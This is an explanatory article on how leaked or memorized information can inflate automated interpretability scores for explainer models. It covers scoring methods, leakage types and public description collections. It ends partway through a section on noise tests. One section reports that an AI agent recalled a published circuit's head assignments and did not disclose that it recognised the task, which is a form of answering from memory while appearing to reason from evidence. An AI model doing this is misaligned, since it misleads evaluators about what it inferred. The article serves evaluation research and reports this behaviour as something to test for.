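# Contamination of explainer models in automated interpretability scores

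## How language models describe features and score the descriptions

In automated interpretability, one language model, the explainer, describes in ordinary words what the internal parts of another, the subject model, respond to. A description can be fluent but wrong, so researchers also score it. A model called the scorer uses the description to predict where in a text the part will be active, and researchers compare these predictions with the part's actual activity.

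*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced this loop of describing and scoring. The subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer. OpenAI published a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons covered.

### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers. A neuron is one position in this list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. If a neuron has a high activation on tokens like "Monday" and "Thursday" and zero activation on others, "days of the week" is a reasonable description of it.

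Most neurons are less tidy. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in several unrelated kinds of context, and then no short phrase fits. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and that each concept corresponds to a direction: a weighted combination of many neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the subject model's activations from a few ingredients at a time. Given a vector of activations $x$, it computes

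$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $M$ and $b$ are learned, and the $f_i$ are directions taken from the rows of $M$. Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term penalises using many directions at once, so at any token nearly all the $c_i$ are zero. Each direction $f_i$ is a feature, $c_i$ is its activation, and the set of directions is a dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes.

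The scoring methods use only one number per token from each feature, so they treat neurons and dictionary directions alike. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines what is being explained as any unit whose activation is a single number. The word "feature" can therefore refer to either a neuron or a dictionary direction.

There are too many of these to label by hand. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 relevant neurons each. At an assumed five minutes per neuron, one person working full time would need almost thirteen years. Dictionaries are larger still. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B that have about 131,000 features at each of 42 layers, some 5.5 million in all. Automating the work makes it affordable. EleutherAI, the research group that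 built the pipeline Paulo and colleagues used, estimated in July 2024 that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open Llama model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the first step of the OpenAI procedure, Bills and colleagues ran the subject model over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its own training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of seminar notes, gives the number of excerpts as 50,000. Bills and colleagues then picked out the excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron.

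The explainer receives five of those excerpts. The original prompt format puts each token on its own line, next to its activation. Cunningham and colleagues, who copied the procedure, rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The explainer must write a short phrase describing what the neuron fires on. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of a neuron that fires on references to "movies, characters, and entertainment".

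A scorer then tests the description. One kind of scorer, called a simulator, predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. It receives the description and some passages that the explainer did not see, without their activations. Cunningham and colleagues used five more passages with high activations and five drawn at random.

The last step compares the predictions with the truth. Write $a_t$ for the true activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, and a bar for the average over all tokens. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

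$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, about 0 when the two have no linear relation, and negative when the predictions tend to fall as the true activations rise.

Take an invented feature that fires on city names and weakly on words about travel, and suppose the explainer has described it as "proper nouns, especially places". On a six-token sentence the numbers might be these:

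| Token | She | flew | to | Paris | in | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Both rows average 2, so the true activations deviate from their mean by −2, 0, −2, 8, −2 and −2, and the predictions by −2, −2, −2, 6, −2 and 2. The products of the paired deviations add up to 4 + 0 + 4 + 48 + 4 − 4 = 56. The squared deviations add up to 80 for the true activations and 56 for the predictions, so $r = 56/\sqrt{80 \times 56} \approx 0.84$. The simulator missed "flew" and wrongly predicted activation at "May", but the score is still high because it predicted the one large activation well, which contributes 48 of the 56. If the description had been "names of months", with a prediction of 6 at "May" and 0 elsewhere, $r$ would be about −0.24.

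In a real run, the sum covers the tokens from all the test passages together, which is 640 tokens in the version with ten passages. Doubling every prediction would leave $r$ unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

The mixture of passages is needed because most features fire so rarely that 640 tokens of random text would usually contain no strong activation, leaving almost nothing to correlate with. Adding high-activation passages fixes this but biases the score. Cunningham and colleagues got markedly lower scores with random passages only, though their dictionary features still scored higher than the alternatives. Oikarinen and colleagues list this "top-and-random" sampling among the practices that fail their basic checks on evaluation metrics, and advise against relying on it alone.

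OpenAI says that the vast majority of its descriptions score poorly, though over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons have one that scored at least 0.8. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a mean score of 0.160 on a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. Among the descriptions of the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

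### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must produce a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed several tests that need less, and two have become standard. In both, the scorer answers yes-or-no questions instead.

In detection the scorer gets the description and a handful of whole passages, and says for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. One of the sample items in Paulo and colleagues' prompt uses a description about American football positions, specifically the tight end. A passage that mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" calls for a yes, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* calls for a no. (The same answer key has a no for a passage about a defensive end, which a reader might well have taken the description to cover.)

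In fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and says whether every marked token fits the description. The right answer is yes when "tight end" is marked in the Gronkowski passage. It is no when "about" and "men" are marked in a passage about offensive line coaches, even though that passage is also about football. To build items whose right answer is no, EleutherAI's 2024 version marked random tokens on which the feature did not activate, and matched their number to the average number of marks in the other items. Choices like these can leave cues that let the scorer answer correctly without using the description.

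The usual summary of the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{yes answers on positive items}}{\text{positive items}} + \frac{\text{no answers on negative items}}{\text{negative items}}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of a scorer's accuracy on positive items, whose correct answer is yes, and its accuracy on negative items, whose correct answer is no. EleutherAI tested detection with 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per feature. A scorer that always said yes would be right on 71% of those passages, but its balanced accuracy would be ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. A scorer with 45 correct yeses and 12 correct noes would get ½(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75. Guessing therefore gives 0.5, and useful scores range from there to 1. In Paulo and colleagues' main test, randomly assigned descriptions had a median score of 0.51 on both measures, compared with roughly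 0.75 for real ones.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports detection and fuzzing scores as AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 for AUC too, but the two kinds of score are not interchangeable.

The three tests can give the same description very different scores. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a Gemma feature that mostly fires on "is" was described as "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the scorer could identify the right kind of word once it was marked, but not which passages would activate the feature. Another feature, described as web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation, since a simulator must also predict which part of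 the address activates the feature. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

### What the scores are for

The most direct use of a score is to judge a single label. Someone who wants to know whether a feature tracks legal language, for example, can check the score before trusting the description, and a pipeline can discard low scorers automatically. But a high score is weaker assurance than it looks. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the OpenAI neurons that scored at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences. The neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they should, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases where the neurons did fire. The paper gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is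 described as "year 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will rarely contain "2001", so the mistake will rarely affect the score.

Researchers also use scores to compare explainers and ways of prompting them. OpenAI found that the average score rises as the explainer becomes more capable. Lee and colleagues kept the explainer fixed and changed how the prompt presented the evidence. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, a plainer format raised the mean simulation score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125; with GPT-4 there was no significant difference overall. A leak that added 0.03 to one explainer's average score and nothing to another's would create a gap about as large as the one Lee and colleagues found with GPT-3.5.

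The third use is to compare dictionaries. To argue that sparse autoencoders find better features than older methods, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each and compared the averages. The autoencoder's average was clearly higher in the early layers but barely higher in the last one. Later papers rank autoencoder designs the same way, often comparing scores from studies that used different texts and explainers. Van der Ben and colleagues doubt that such rankings mean much. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description, and these choices together affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation scores on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

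In all of these uses, people read the score as a measure of what the explainer worked out from the passages in its prompt. Contamination is any other route by which information about the test features or test items reaches the explainer or the scorer. It could happen in three main ways. The explainer may have seen published descriptions of the same features during its own training, which is possible for any recent model because OpenAI's release has been public since 2023. It may also have trained on the same text as the subject model, and familiarity with that text could let it guess what a feature responds to with little use of the activations. Finally, its prompts, worked examples or training data may come from the same features or passages as the test. This happens on a small scale in EleutherAI's current pipeline, where Chen found that 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had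 also gone to the explainer.

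## Deciding what a score is meant to show and which leaks could inflate it

Whether one of these leaks invalidates a result depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the score, so an evaluator should write that conclusion down before looking for leaks.

### Three claims behind one number

People use the same score to judge descriptions, explainers and dictionaries. It can also be evidence about a subject model. For example, Bills and colleagues raised their scores by training models with different activation functions, the functions that neurons apply to their input.

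Each use relies on one of these claims:

- The description claim: this description predicts when this feature fires.
- The explainer claim: this explainer, or this way of prompting it, can describe features that nobody has described before.
- The dictionary claim: the features of this dictionary, or the neurons of this subject model, are interpretable, in the sense that short descriptions can predict them.

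Suppose an explainer was trained on OpenAI's release of neuron descriptions. It recognises a GPT-2 XL neuron from the passages in its prompt and repeats the published description from memory. The scorer uses that description to predict the neuron's activations on newly written passages, and the correlation is 0.8. The score supports the claim that the description predicts the neuron's activations, which is true regardless of who wrote it, but not the claim that the explainer can work out a description from passages, because it recalled this one.

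Recall is less clearly a problem for the dictionary claim. A dictionary is interpretable if short descriptions can predict its features, no matter who found them. Recall may even make the score more accurate, since a weak explainer misses descriptions that a better one would find. But people mostly use average scores to rank dictionaries, and recall distorts a ranking when one dictionary's descriptions have been online for years and the other dictionary came out last month. The autoencoder's design had so little effect on scores in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments that a small leak could be enough to reverse such a ranking.

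Contamination can break the description claim in only two ways. First, the test passages can leak to the explainer. For example, if a feature fires on the names of rivers but the strongest test passages all happen to be about the Danube, an explainer that has seen those passages with their activations may write "the Danube", which scores well on them and fails on every other river. Second, the scorer can have memorized the activations. As Chen describes it, OpenAI's release contains the passages that GPT-4 was scored on, the true activations, and GPT-4's prediction for every token, all next to the neuron's description. A scorer trained on the release might produce the right numbers for a passage it has memorized, even with a useless description. An explainer that repeats the published wording would make this easier, because the scorer would have been trained on that wording alongside those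 passages. This is conjecture, but it can easily be ruled out by running the subject model on text written after the explainer's and scorer's training ended, which neither can have seen.

Some evaluations leave out activations and check only whether the explainer's description agrees with a published one. This measure is the most exposed to recall, because an explainer can get full marks without any evidence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used it on circuits, which are groups of model components that carry out a task together. They found that the language model behind their automated researcher could recite one published circuit from memory.

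Scoring explainers by their agreement with published labels also rewards them for repeating published mistakes. Earlier researchers had labelled one component of Pythia-160M, a small language model, a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An explainer that repeated the old label would have scored higher than one that correctly described the component's behaviour.

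### How the routes fit the known types of leakage

Other sciences that use machine learning have the same problem and call it leakage. *Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich) defines it as information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 22 papers across 17 fields that documented such errors, affecting 294 papers, and they call this a lower bound. By May 2024 their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 papers affected.

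Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil war. Four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and only those four had errors. After the errors were corrected, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. The leaks had affected logistic regression too, but the complex models benefited more from them. Leaks could similarly distort comparisons between explainers, since a larger model may have memorized more of its training data.

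Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three types:

- No clean separation of training and test data. There may be no test set at all, or the same cases may appear in both sets. Researchers may also have prepared the data, or chosen the model's inputs, using both sets together.
- Illegitimate inputs. The model receives information it would not have in real use. One study predicted hypertension from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for hypertension.
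- Test data from outside the population of interest. The test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about. They may come from the wrong period or from the same people as the training cases, or the difficult ones may be missing.

Overlap between an explainer's examples and its test fits this scheme best. When the explainer has already seen some of the test passages with their activations, as happens in EleutherAI's pipeline, the training and test data are not separate. Fine-tuning an explainer on some features and then testing it on new passages for the same features is a different error, because the test samples the wrong population. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that had different observations of the same patient in training and test, although its claim was about new patients. New passages for a feature used in training are like new images of a patient used in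 training, so the claim about the explainer needs to be tested on held-out features.

Published descriptions fit less well. They resemble an illegitimate input, and they are one for an agent that can look them up while it works. But an ordinary explainer has them in its weights, where an evaluator cannot delete them like a column in a spreadsheet. The target is also the activations, which a published description may predict badly. The explainer's training data contains the answer itself only when the score measures agreement with the published text, and in that case the evaluation has failed to separate training data from test data.

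Shared training text is the hardest to classify. It most resembles dependence between training and test cases, which Kapoor and Narayanan put under the population type, but the explainer has only read the text and has never seen an activation. Kapoor and Narayanan also don't count dependence as leakage if the claim is about cases with the same dependence. Large language models train on much of the same web text, so this exception could apply to a claim about describing the next such model, but not to a claim that also covered a model trained on hospital records.

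The population therefore has to be part of the claim. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out how much this matters when economists use language models to predict outcomes from texts. Let $D_r$ be 1 if the researcher's sample includes text $r$ and 0 otherwise, let $t_r$ record whether the model trained on it, and let $\ell_r$ be the model's error on it. The total error in the sample then differs from the total they want to know by

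$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_r D_r\Big(\frac{q(t_r \mid D_r = 1)}{q(t_r)} - 1\Big)\,\ell_r\Big]$$

where $q$ is a probability. The inner bracket is zero when learning that a text is in the sample tells one nothing about whether the model trained on it. The sum is also zero if the bracket varies but has no relation to the model's errors.

A simpler version is enough for features. Let $p$ be the share of test features that are exposed, $p^*$ the share in the population the claim is about, and $g$ the average change in score that exposure causes. If the two groups of features would otherwise score the same on average, then

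$$\text{bias} = (p - p^*)\,g$$

Every neuron in GPT-2 XL has a published description, so for a recent explainer $p$ may be close to 1. If the claim is about an unreleased subject model, $p^*$ is 0 and the bias equals $g$. If the claim is only about the scores of this explainer's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, $p^*$ equals $p$ and there is no bias. Ludwig and colleagues make the same point about a researcher who has every bill from a period of congressional history and wants only to describe those bills. Leakage does not affect that description, but the researcher cannot extend it to future bills.

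### The direction of the bias

The scoring method matters as well as the route and the claim. A scorer needs a detailed memory to reproduce activations token by token, but a vague one may be enough to answer the yes-or-no questions used in detection. Simulation can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI's *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* discusses a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given a broad description could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. An explainer that remembers only the rough subject of a published description could therefore still score well under simulation.

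The directions below follow from these arguments and not from measurements. "Up" means that the score overstates the claim.

| Route | Scoring method | Description claim | Explainer claim | Dictionary claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published descriptions | Simulation | None on new passages. Up if the scorer remembers activations | Up if the remembered description is good, even if too broad. Down if it is wrong | Small for one dictionary alone. Up against a rival with fewer published descriptions |
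| Published descriptions | Detection, fuzzing | None on new passages. Up if the scorer remembers which passages were positive | Up or down, as in simulation, but negative items that nearly fit will penalise a broad description | Same as in simulation |
| Published descriptions | Agreement with published description | Up, because a false description also matches itself | Up, because reciting is enough | Up for a documented dictionary. A new one has nothing to match |
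| Shared training text | Simulation, detection, fuzzing | None, because knowing a passage does not reveal its activations | Up if the claim covers models trained on other text. Down if the explainer trusts its expectations over the activations | Up against a model trained on text the explainer does not know |
| Shared training text | Agreement with published description | Up, because models with similar training tend to make the same guess, right or wrong | Up, because a good guess can replace evidence | Up where the published descriptions were themselves such guesses |
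| Overlapping examples, prompts or training data | Simulation | Up if the test passages overlap, because the explainer can fit its wording to them | Up, because the explainer has practised on the test features | Up for the dictionary that supplied the examples |
| Overlapping examples, prompts or training data | Detection, fuzzing | Up, mainly through positive items if the explainer saw only activating passages | Up, because the explainer has practised on the test features | Up for the dictionary that supplied the examples |
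| Overlapping examples, prompts or training data | Agreement with published description | Up if the examples include the published text | Up, also because the explainer picks up the style of the published text | Up for the dictionary that supplied the examples |

An evaluator who wants to support only the description claim can ignore most of this table, as long as the test passages are new and the score depends on activations. The explainer claim is harder to support because every contamination route can bias it under every scoring method.

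### When contamination lowers a score

Most of OpenAI's published descriptions score poorly, so a modern explainer lowers its score if it repeats one from memory when it could have written a better one from the passages. Even the best descriptions are not safe to copy, because they make errors on new sentences, and Huang and colleagues found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

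Feature numbers in a dictionary are arbitrary, so if a developer retrains the dictionary, feature 4,012 will probably be an unrelated direction. An explainer that reproduces an outdated description linked to that number will then describe a feature that no longer exists.

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports a case in finance where a model's prior knowledge hurt its performance. GPT-3.5 judged whether headlines were good or bad news for a company, using both the real headlines and anonymised versions, and the researchers compared trading strategies based on the two sets of judgments. For headlines from the model's training period, they expected the real names to give an advantage, because the model could draw on knowledge of later events. But general knowledge about the companies interfered with its judgments and outweighed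 any such advantage, so the anonymised headlines gave better results. The effect was strongest for large companies, about which the model presumably had the most knowledge, and the difference was no longer statistically significant for headlines from after the training period.

Activation verbalization, where one model describes another's internal activations in words, is a parallel case closer to interpretability. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that when the two models had learned conflicting facts, the answers followed the describing model's knowledge more than the other model's.

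$g$ can therefore be negative, or close to zero even when exposure changes individual scores a great deal. Good remembered descriptions may raise some features' scores by as much as bad ones lower others. An unchanged average doesn't show that an explainer is uncontaminated, so the features are worth examining one by one.

### Where general knowledge ends and leakage begins

One objection is that if every benefit of training counts as contamination, there is nothing left to measure, because explainers are useful for what they learned in training. To describe a feature that fires on American football positions, for example, an explainer must have learned what a tight end is from its training data, just as it may have learned published feature descriptions.

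A reasonable place to draw the line is between knowledge of the world and knowledge of this particular feature or these test items. To see which of them an explainer is using, keep the evidence and change the feature's identity. Imagine a twin of the football feature in a subject model that nobody has released, with the same activations on the same passages. Knowing about football helps the explainer equally with both. Remembering that someone published the label "tight end" helps only with the released one. If $S(e, i)$ is the explainer's score when it has evidence $e$ about feature $i$, the effect of leakage is

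$$S(e, \text{exposed feature}) - S(e, \text{unexposed twin})$$

General knowledge cancels out of this difference, and so does the difficulty of the feature.

The twin does not settle the case of shared training text, since the explainer may be just as good at guessing what the twin responds to. A researcher can test that case by keeping the feature's apparent subject and changing the evidence, for example by giving the explainer the same football passages but with the activations on "kickoff" and "penalty" instead of on players' positions. An explainer that uses its knowledge to interpret the evidence will change its description. If it still writes "football positions", it is using knowledge in place of evidence. This may not strictly be leakage, because the explainer has received no hidden information about the feature, but it undermines the explainer claim in the same way.

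Real features rarely have exact twins, so evaluators have to compare exposed features with similar unexposed ones. They could also check whether scores rise with an explainer's familiarity with a feature. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a similar test. It estimates how well a language model already knows each news headline, then tests whether the model's forecasts of stock returns work better for the headlines it knows. A rise of one standard deviation in familiarity strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32% of its average size. A similar result for explainers would need careful interpretation, because well-known features, such as a neuron that fires on days of the week, may simply be easier to describe.

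Even with tests, researchers must judge what the explainer may use. Kapoor and Narayanan say that whether an input is legitimate depends on the problem and takes knowledge of the field, so they ask researchers to state and defend their choice, using a template of 21 questions. For an explainer, the answer should cover what it can look up as well as what it has learned. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for instance, fetches a feature's activations from Neuronpedia, a public website that also hosts feature descriptions. Such a method is meant to use the activations as evidence, but a published description of the same feature would be a leak if the claim is that the agent can describe new features.

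Telling a model to ignore information it should not have is no substitute for withholding that information. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of congressional bills, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore everything after the date of each bill, it completed 330. With financial headlines, exact completions rose from 60 to 73 under the same instruction.

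## Checking whether the explainer has read and remembers published descriptions

An explainer can only remember a description that someone published before its training ended, and the memory can only affect a score if something in the prompt triggers it. Both conditions are easy to check. If either fails, there is little reason to test the explainer's memory directly, which takes more work.

### What is public and since when

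Four public collections matter most for this check:

| Collection | What it describes | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | May 2023 |
| Neuronpedia | At first GPT-2 neurons, now mainly sparse-autoencoder features of several models | Summer 2023, and still growing |
| EleutherAI's dataset | Sparse-autoencoder features, including those of Gemma 2 9B | October 2024 |
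| Transluce's database | The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta | October 2024 |

It is hardest to tell when Neuronpedia's descriptions were published. The site started with OpenAI's data, as a game in which visitors wrote and voted on neuron descriptions, and later became a research site for sparse autoencoders. A feature's description may therefore be years newer than the site. Research groups also share descriptions, and copies can end up in other people's papers and code. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues thank Transluce, a research lab, for its neuron-description data and Neuronpedia for its descriptions and activations.

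GPT-4 could not have remembered OpenAI's descriptions when it wrote them in 2023, because they did not exist yet. OpenAI also said that nearly all of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Explainers used in 2026 could have seen those descriptions in training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 to describe features, and Haklay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to describe circuit components and GPT-5 to judge the results.

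| Model | Developer's stated cut-off | Could have trained on OpenAI's release | Could have trained on EleutherAI's or Transluce's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | September 2021 | No | No |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | October 2023 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Use its release date, September 2024 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | Yes | Yes |

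These cut-off dates are approximate. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of material from after its cut-off, and the Mistral model's date comes from the default instructions that Mistral supplies with it. A feature published within a few months of a cut-off therefore belongs in neither group.

The relevant date is when the feature was learned, which can be later than the subject model's release. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* labels its dictionaries by random seed, which suggests that the researchers trained them for the study. If so, the two explainers could not have read descriptions of those exact features, because none had been published. The study also has each explainer test the descriptions that the other wrote. This is a sensible precaution against a model favouring its own phrasing, but it would not help with features whose descriptions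 had been published, since both models are recent enough to have read OpenAI's release.

A "yes" in the table means only that a model could have trained on the descriptions. None of these developers has published a list of the pages it trained on, so there is no public evidence that any of them used the descriptions or avoided them. The way a collection is stored probably affects whether a crawler finds it. OpenAI put its descriptions in cloud storage as data files for programs to download, and a crawler that follows links from page to page may never reach them. Neuronpedia gives each feature its own web page, with the model, layer and feature number in the address. These pages are much easier to crawl, and they also put the feature number beside the description.

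An evaluator can learn a little more by looking up the descriptions' web addresses in the index of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages many developers train on. A listed page was available to anyone using that archive, but an unlisted page may still have been in the explainer's training data, since large developers also run their own crawlers. The only conclusive check is to use an explainer with public training data, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, and search the data for the descriptions.

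### What recall needs

Even if the explainer memorized some published descriptions during training, it can recall one only if the prompt contains something it learned together with that description. The standard pipeline gives the explainer passages and activations, but not the layer or feature number, and often not the name of the subject model. Recall therefore depends on the passages, and is possible only if the explainer saw the same passages beside the description in training.

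OpenAI's release stores the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons together with passages that activate them. A single passage is a poor cue for recalling a description, because the same sentence activates many neurons with different descriptions. The five passages that activate a neuron most strongly come much closer to identifying it. An evaluator who reuses the published passages, or finds the same ones by searching the same text for the strongest activations, therefore gives the explainer the best available cue for recalling the published description. Using passages written after the explainer's training cut-off removes this cue.

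The explainer could also use a feature's identifier, such as "layer 20, neuron 1,234 of GPT-2 XL", to recall a published description. The identifier may end up in the prompt unintentionally, for example when a template inserts it to make the output easier to file or a tool returns a record that contains it. Evaluators should read a few complete prompts exactly as the explainer receives them, including tool outputs, and delete any model names, layer numbers, feature numbers and web addresses that the method doesn't need.

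Such names are hard to avoid in circuit analysis. Many of a circuit's components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and researchers refer to each head by its layer and its number within that layer. The best evidence of recall in interpretability comes from circuit analysis.

### A circuit that Claude had memorized

Haklay and colleagues published their study in March 2026. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that human researchers had already described, to see whether it would arrive at the same descriptions. There were six tasks:

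| Task | Subject model | What the subject model has to do | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 Small | Continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | 18 heads |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | The same | 14 heads |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | Complete the end year of a war so that it is later than the start year | 8 heads and 4 MLP layers |
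| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | Supply the last letter of an acronym such as CEO | 8 heads |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | Give the colour of one object from a list | 27 heads |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Remember which object is in which box | 64 heads |

MLP layers are the parts of the network that contain the neurons. The agent analysed one component at a time. Its prompt gave the component's layer and head number and examples of the task, so it had the complete key for recalling a published description. The agent could look at which tokens a head attended to, convert the head's output into predictions of the next word, or replace that output with the head's output on a different sentence and see how the subject model's answer changed. After each round, it wrote several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component.

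For comparison, a simpler system gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one step, which is closer to how explainers work on neurons and dictionary features. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles that the human researchers had published for that circuit. Both systems did well by this measure, though neither matched the experts consistently, and the agent was no better overall than the one-step system.

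Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude to list every head in the indirect-object circuit and its role, giving it only the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no experimental results or web access. The answer they print cites the original 2022 paper and puts 16 of the 18 heads in the correct group. It omits the two "negative name movers", which lower the probability of the names they attend to, and wrongly adds two heads to the group that detects repeated names. Claude must have learned the head numbers from published material, because they are an accident of how GPT-2 Small was trained and nobody could get this many right by reasoning about the task.

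GPT-5, the judge, recalled less. It gave the wrong title for the paper and put only six of the 18 heads in the correct group. A judge's recall can still matter, because the sample summary that Haklay and colleagues print from the agent begins with "Layer 9, Head 9". A judge that has memorized the circuit could use those numbers to match the head to its published role, even if the rest of the description were wrong. Removing the numbers before judging would prevent this and has no downside.

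Ordinary inspection would probably not have revealed that Claude remembered the published circuit, for three reasons that Haklay and colleagues list. Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's vocabulary, although the one-step system once called head 9.9 a "name mover". The descriptions were also imperfect, even though Claude could list nearly the whole circuit when asked, so a check for suspiciously high scores could easily have found no problem.

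Claude said every time that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit. It then said such a circuit would have to bind each object to its box, store the pairing, find the box named in the question, and retrieve the object. This broadly agrees with what the human researchers found, so a judge comparing descriptions might give it credit. Haklay and colleagues call this informed guessing and point out that it is easy when there are only a few well-known kinds of behaviour.

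Details can show whether an explainer is remembering a published description or guessing. Claude suggested that retrieval would happen in layers 8 to 11, which would be reasonable for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. But the circuit is in LLaMA-7B, where the heads that fetch the object are in layers 14 to 29. An explainer that hasn't read the description can guess the roles in a circuit but has no way to infer arbitrary details, so a recall test should ask for those.

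Evaluators can also use the two versions of the indirect-object task to detect recall. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia-160M the head with that number is an ordinary name mover, which raises the probability of the name. An agent that analyses the Pythia head and reports the GPT-2 role is reciting from memory. Evaluators can run a similar test on dictionary features by labelling an unrelated feature's passages with the number of a well-documented feature.

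It is uncertain how far this result extends to neuron descriptions. Papers and tutorials have described 18 heads in the indirect-object circuit many times, and language models memorize repeated text far more readily than text they see once. The description of a typical GPT-2 XL neuron may exist in only one or two places, among 307,200 others in the same format, so explainers probably recall descriptions of random neurons much less often. The risk is greater for neurons that people have written about, which evaluators also like to use as examples.

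### Adding noise to the evidence

Knowing the answer does not prove that Claude used it. To find out, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results and measured how much worse the descriptions became. For each result they made a shuffled copy, in which, for example, the attention weights were the same but belonged to different tokens. Both systems then received the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original result} + \alpha\cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

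with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. At 0 the evidence is intact, and at 1 only the shuffled copy is left. They ran each level three times on the GPT-2 Small version of the indirect-object task. If Claude were simply reciting, noise should make little difference.

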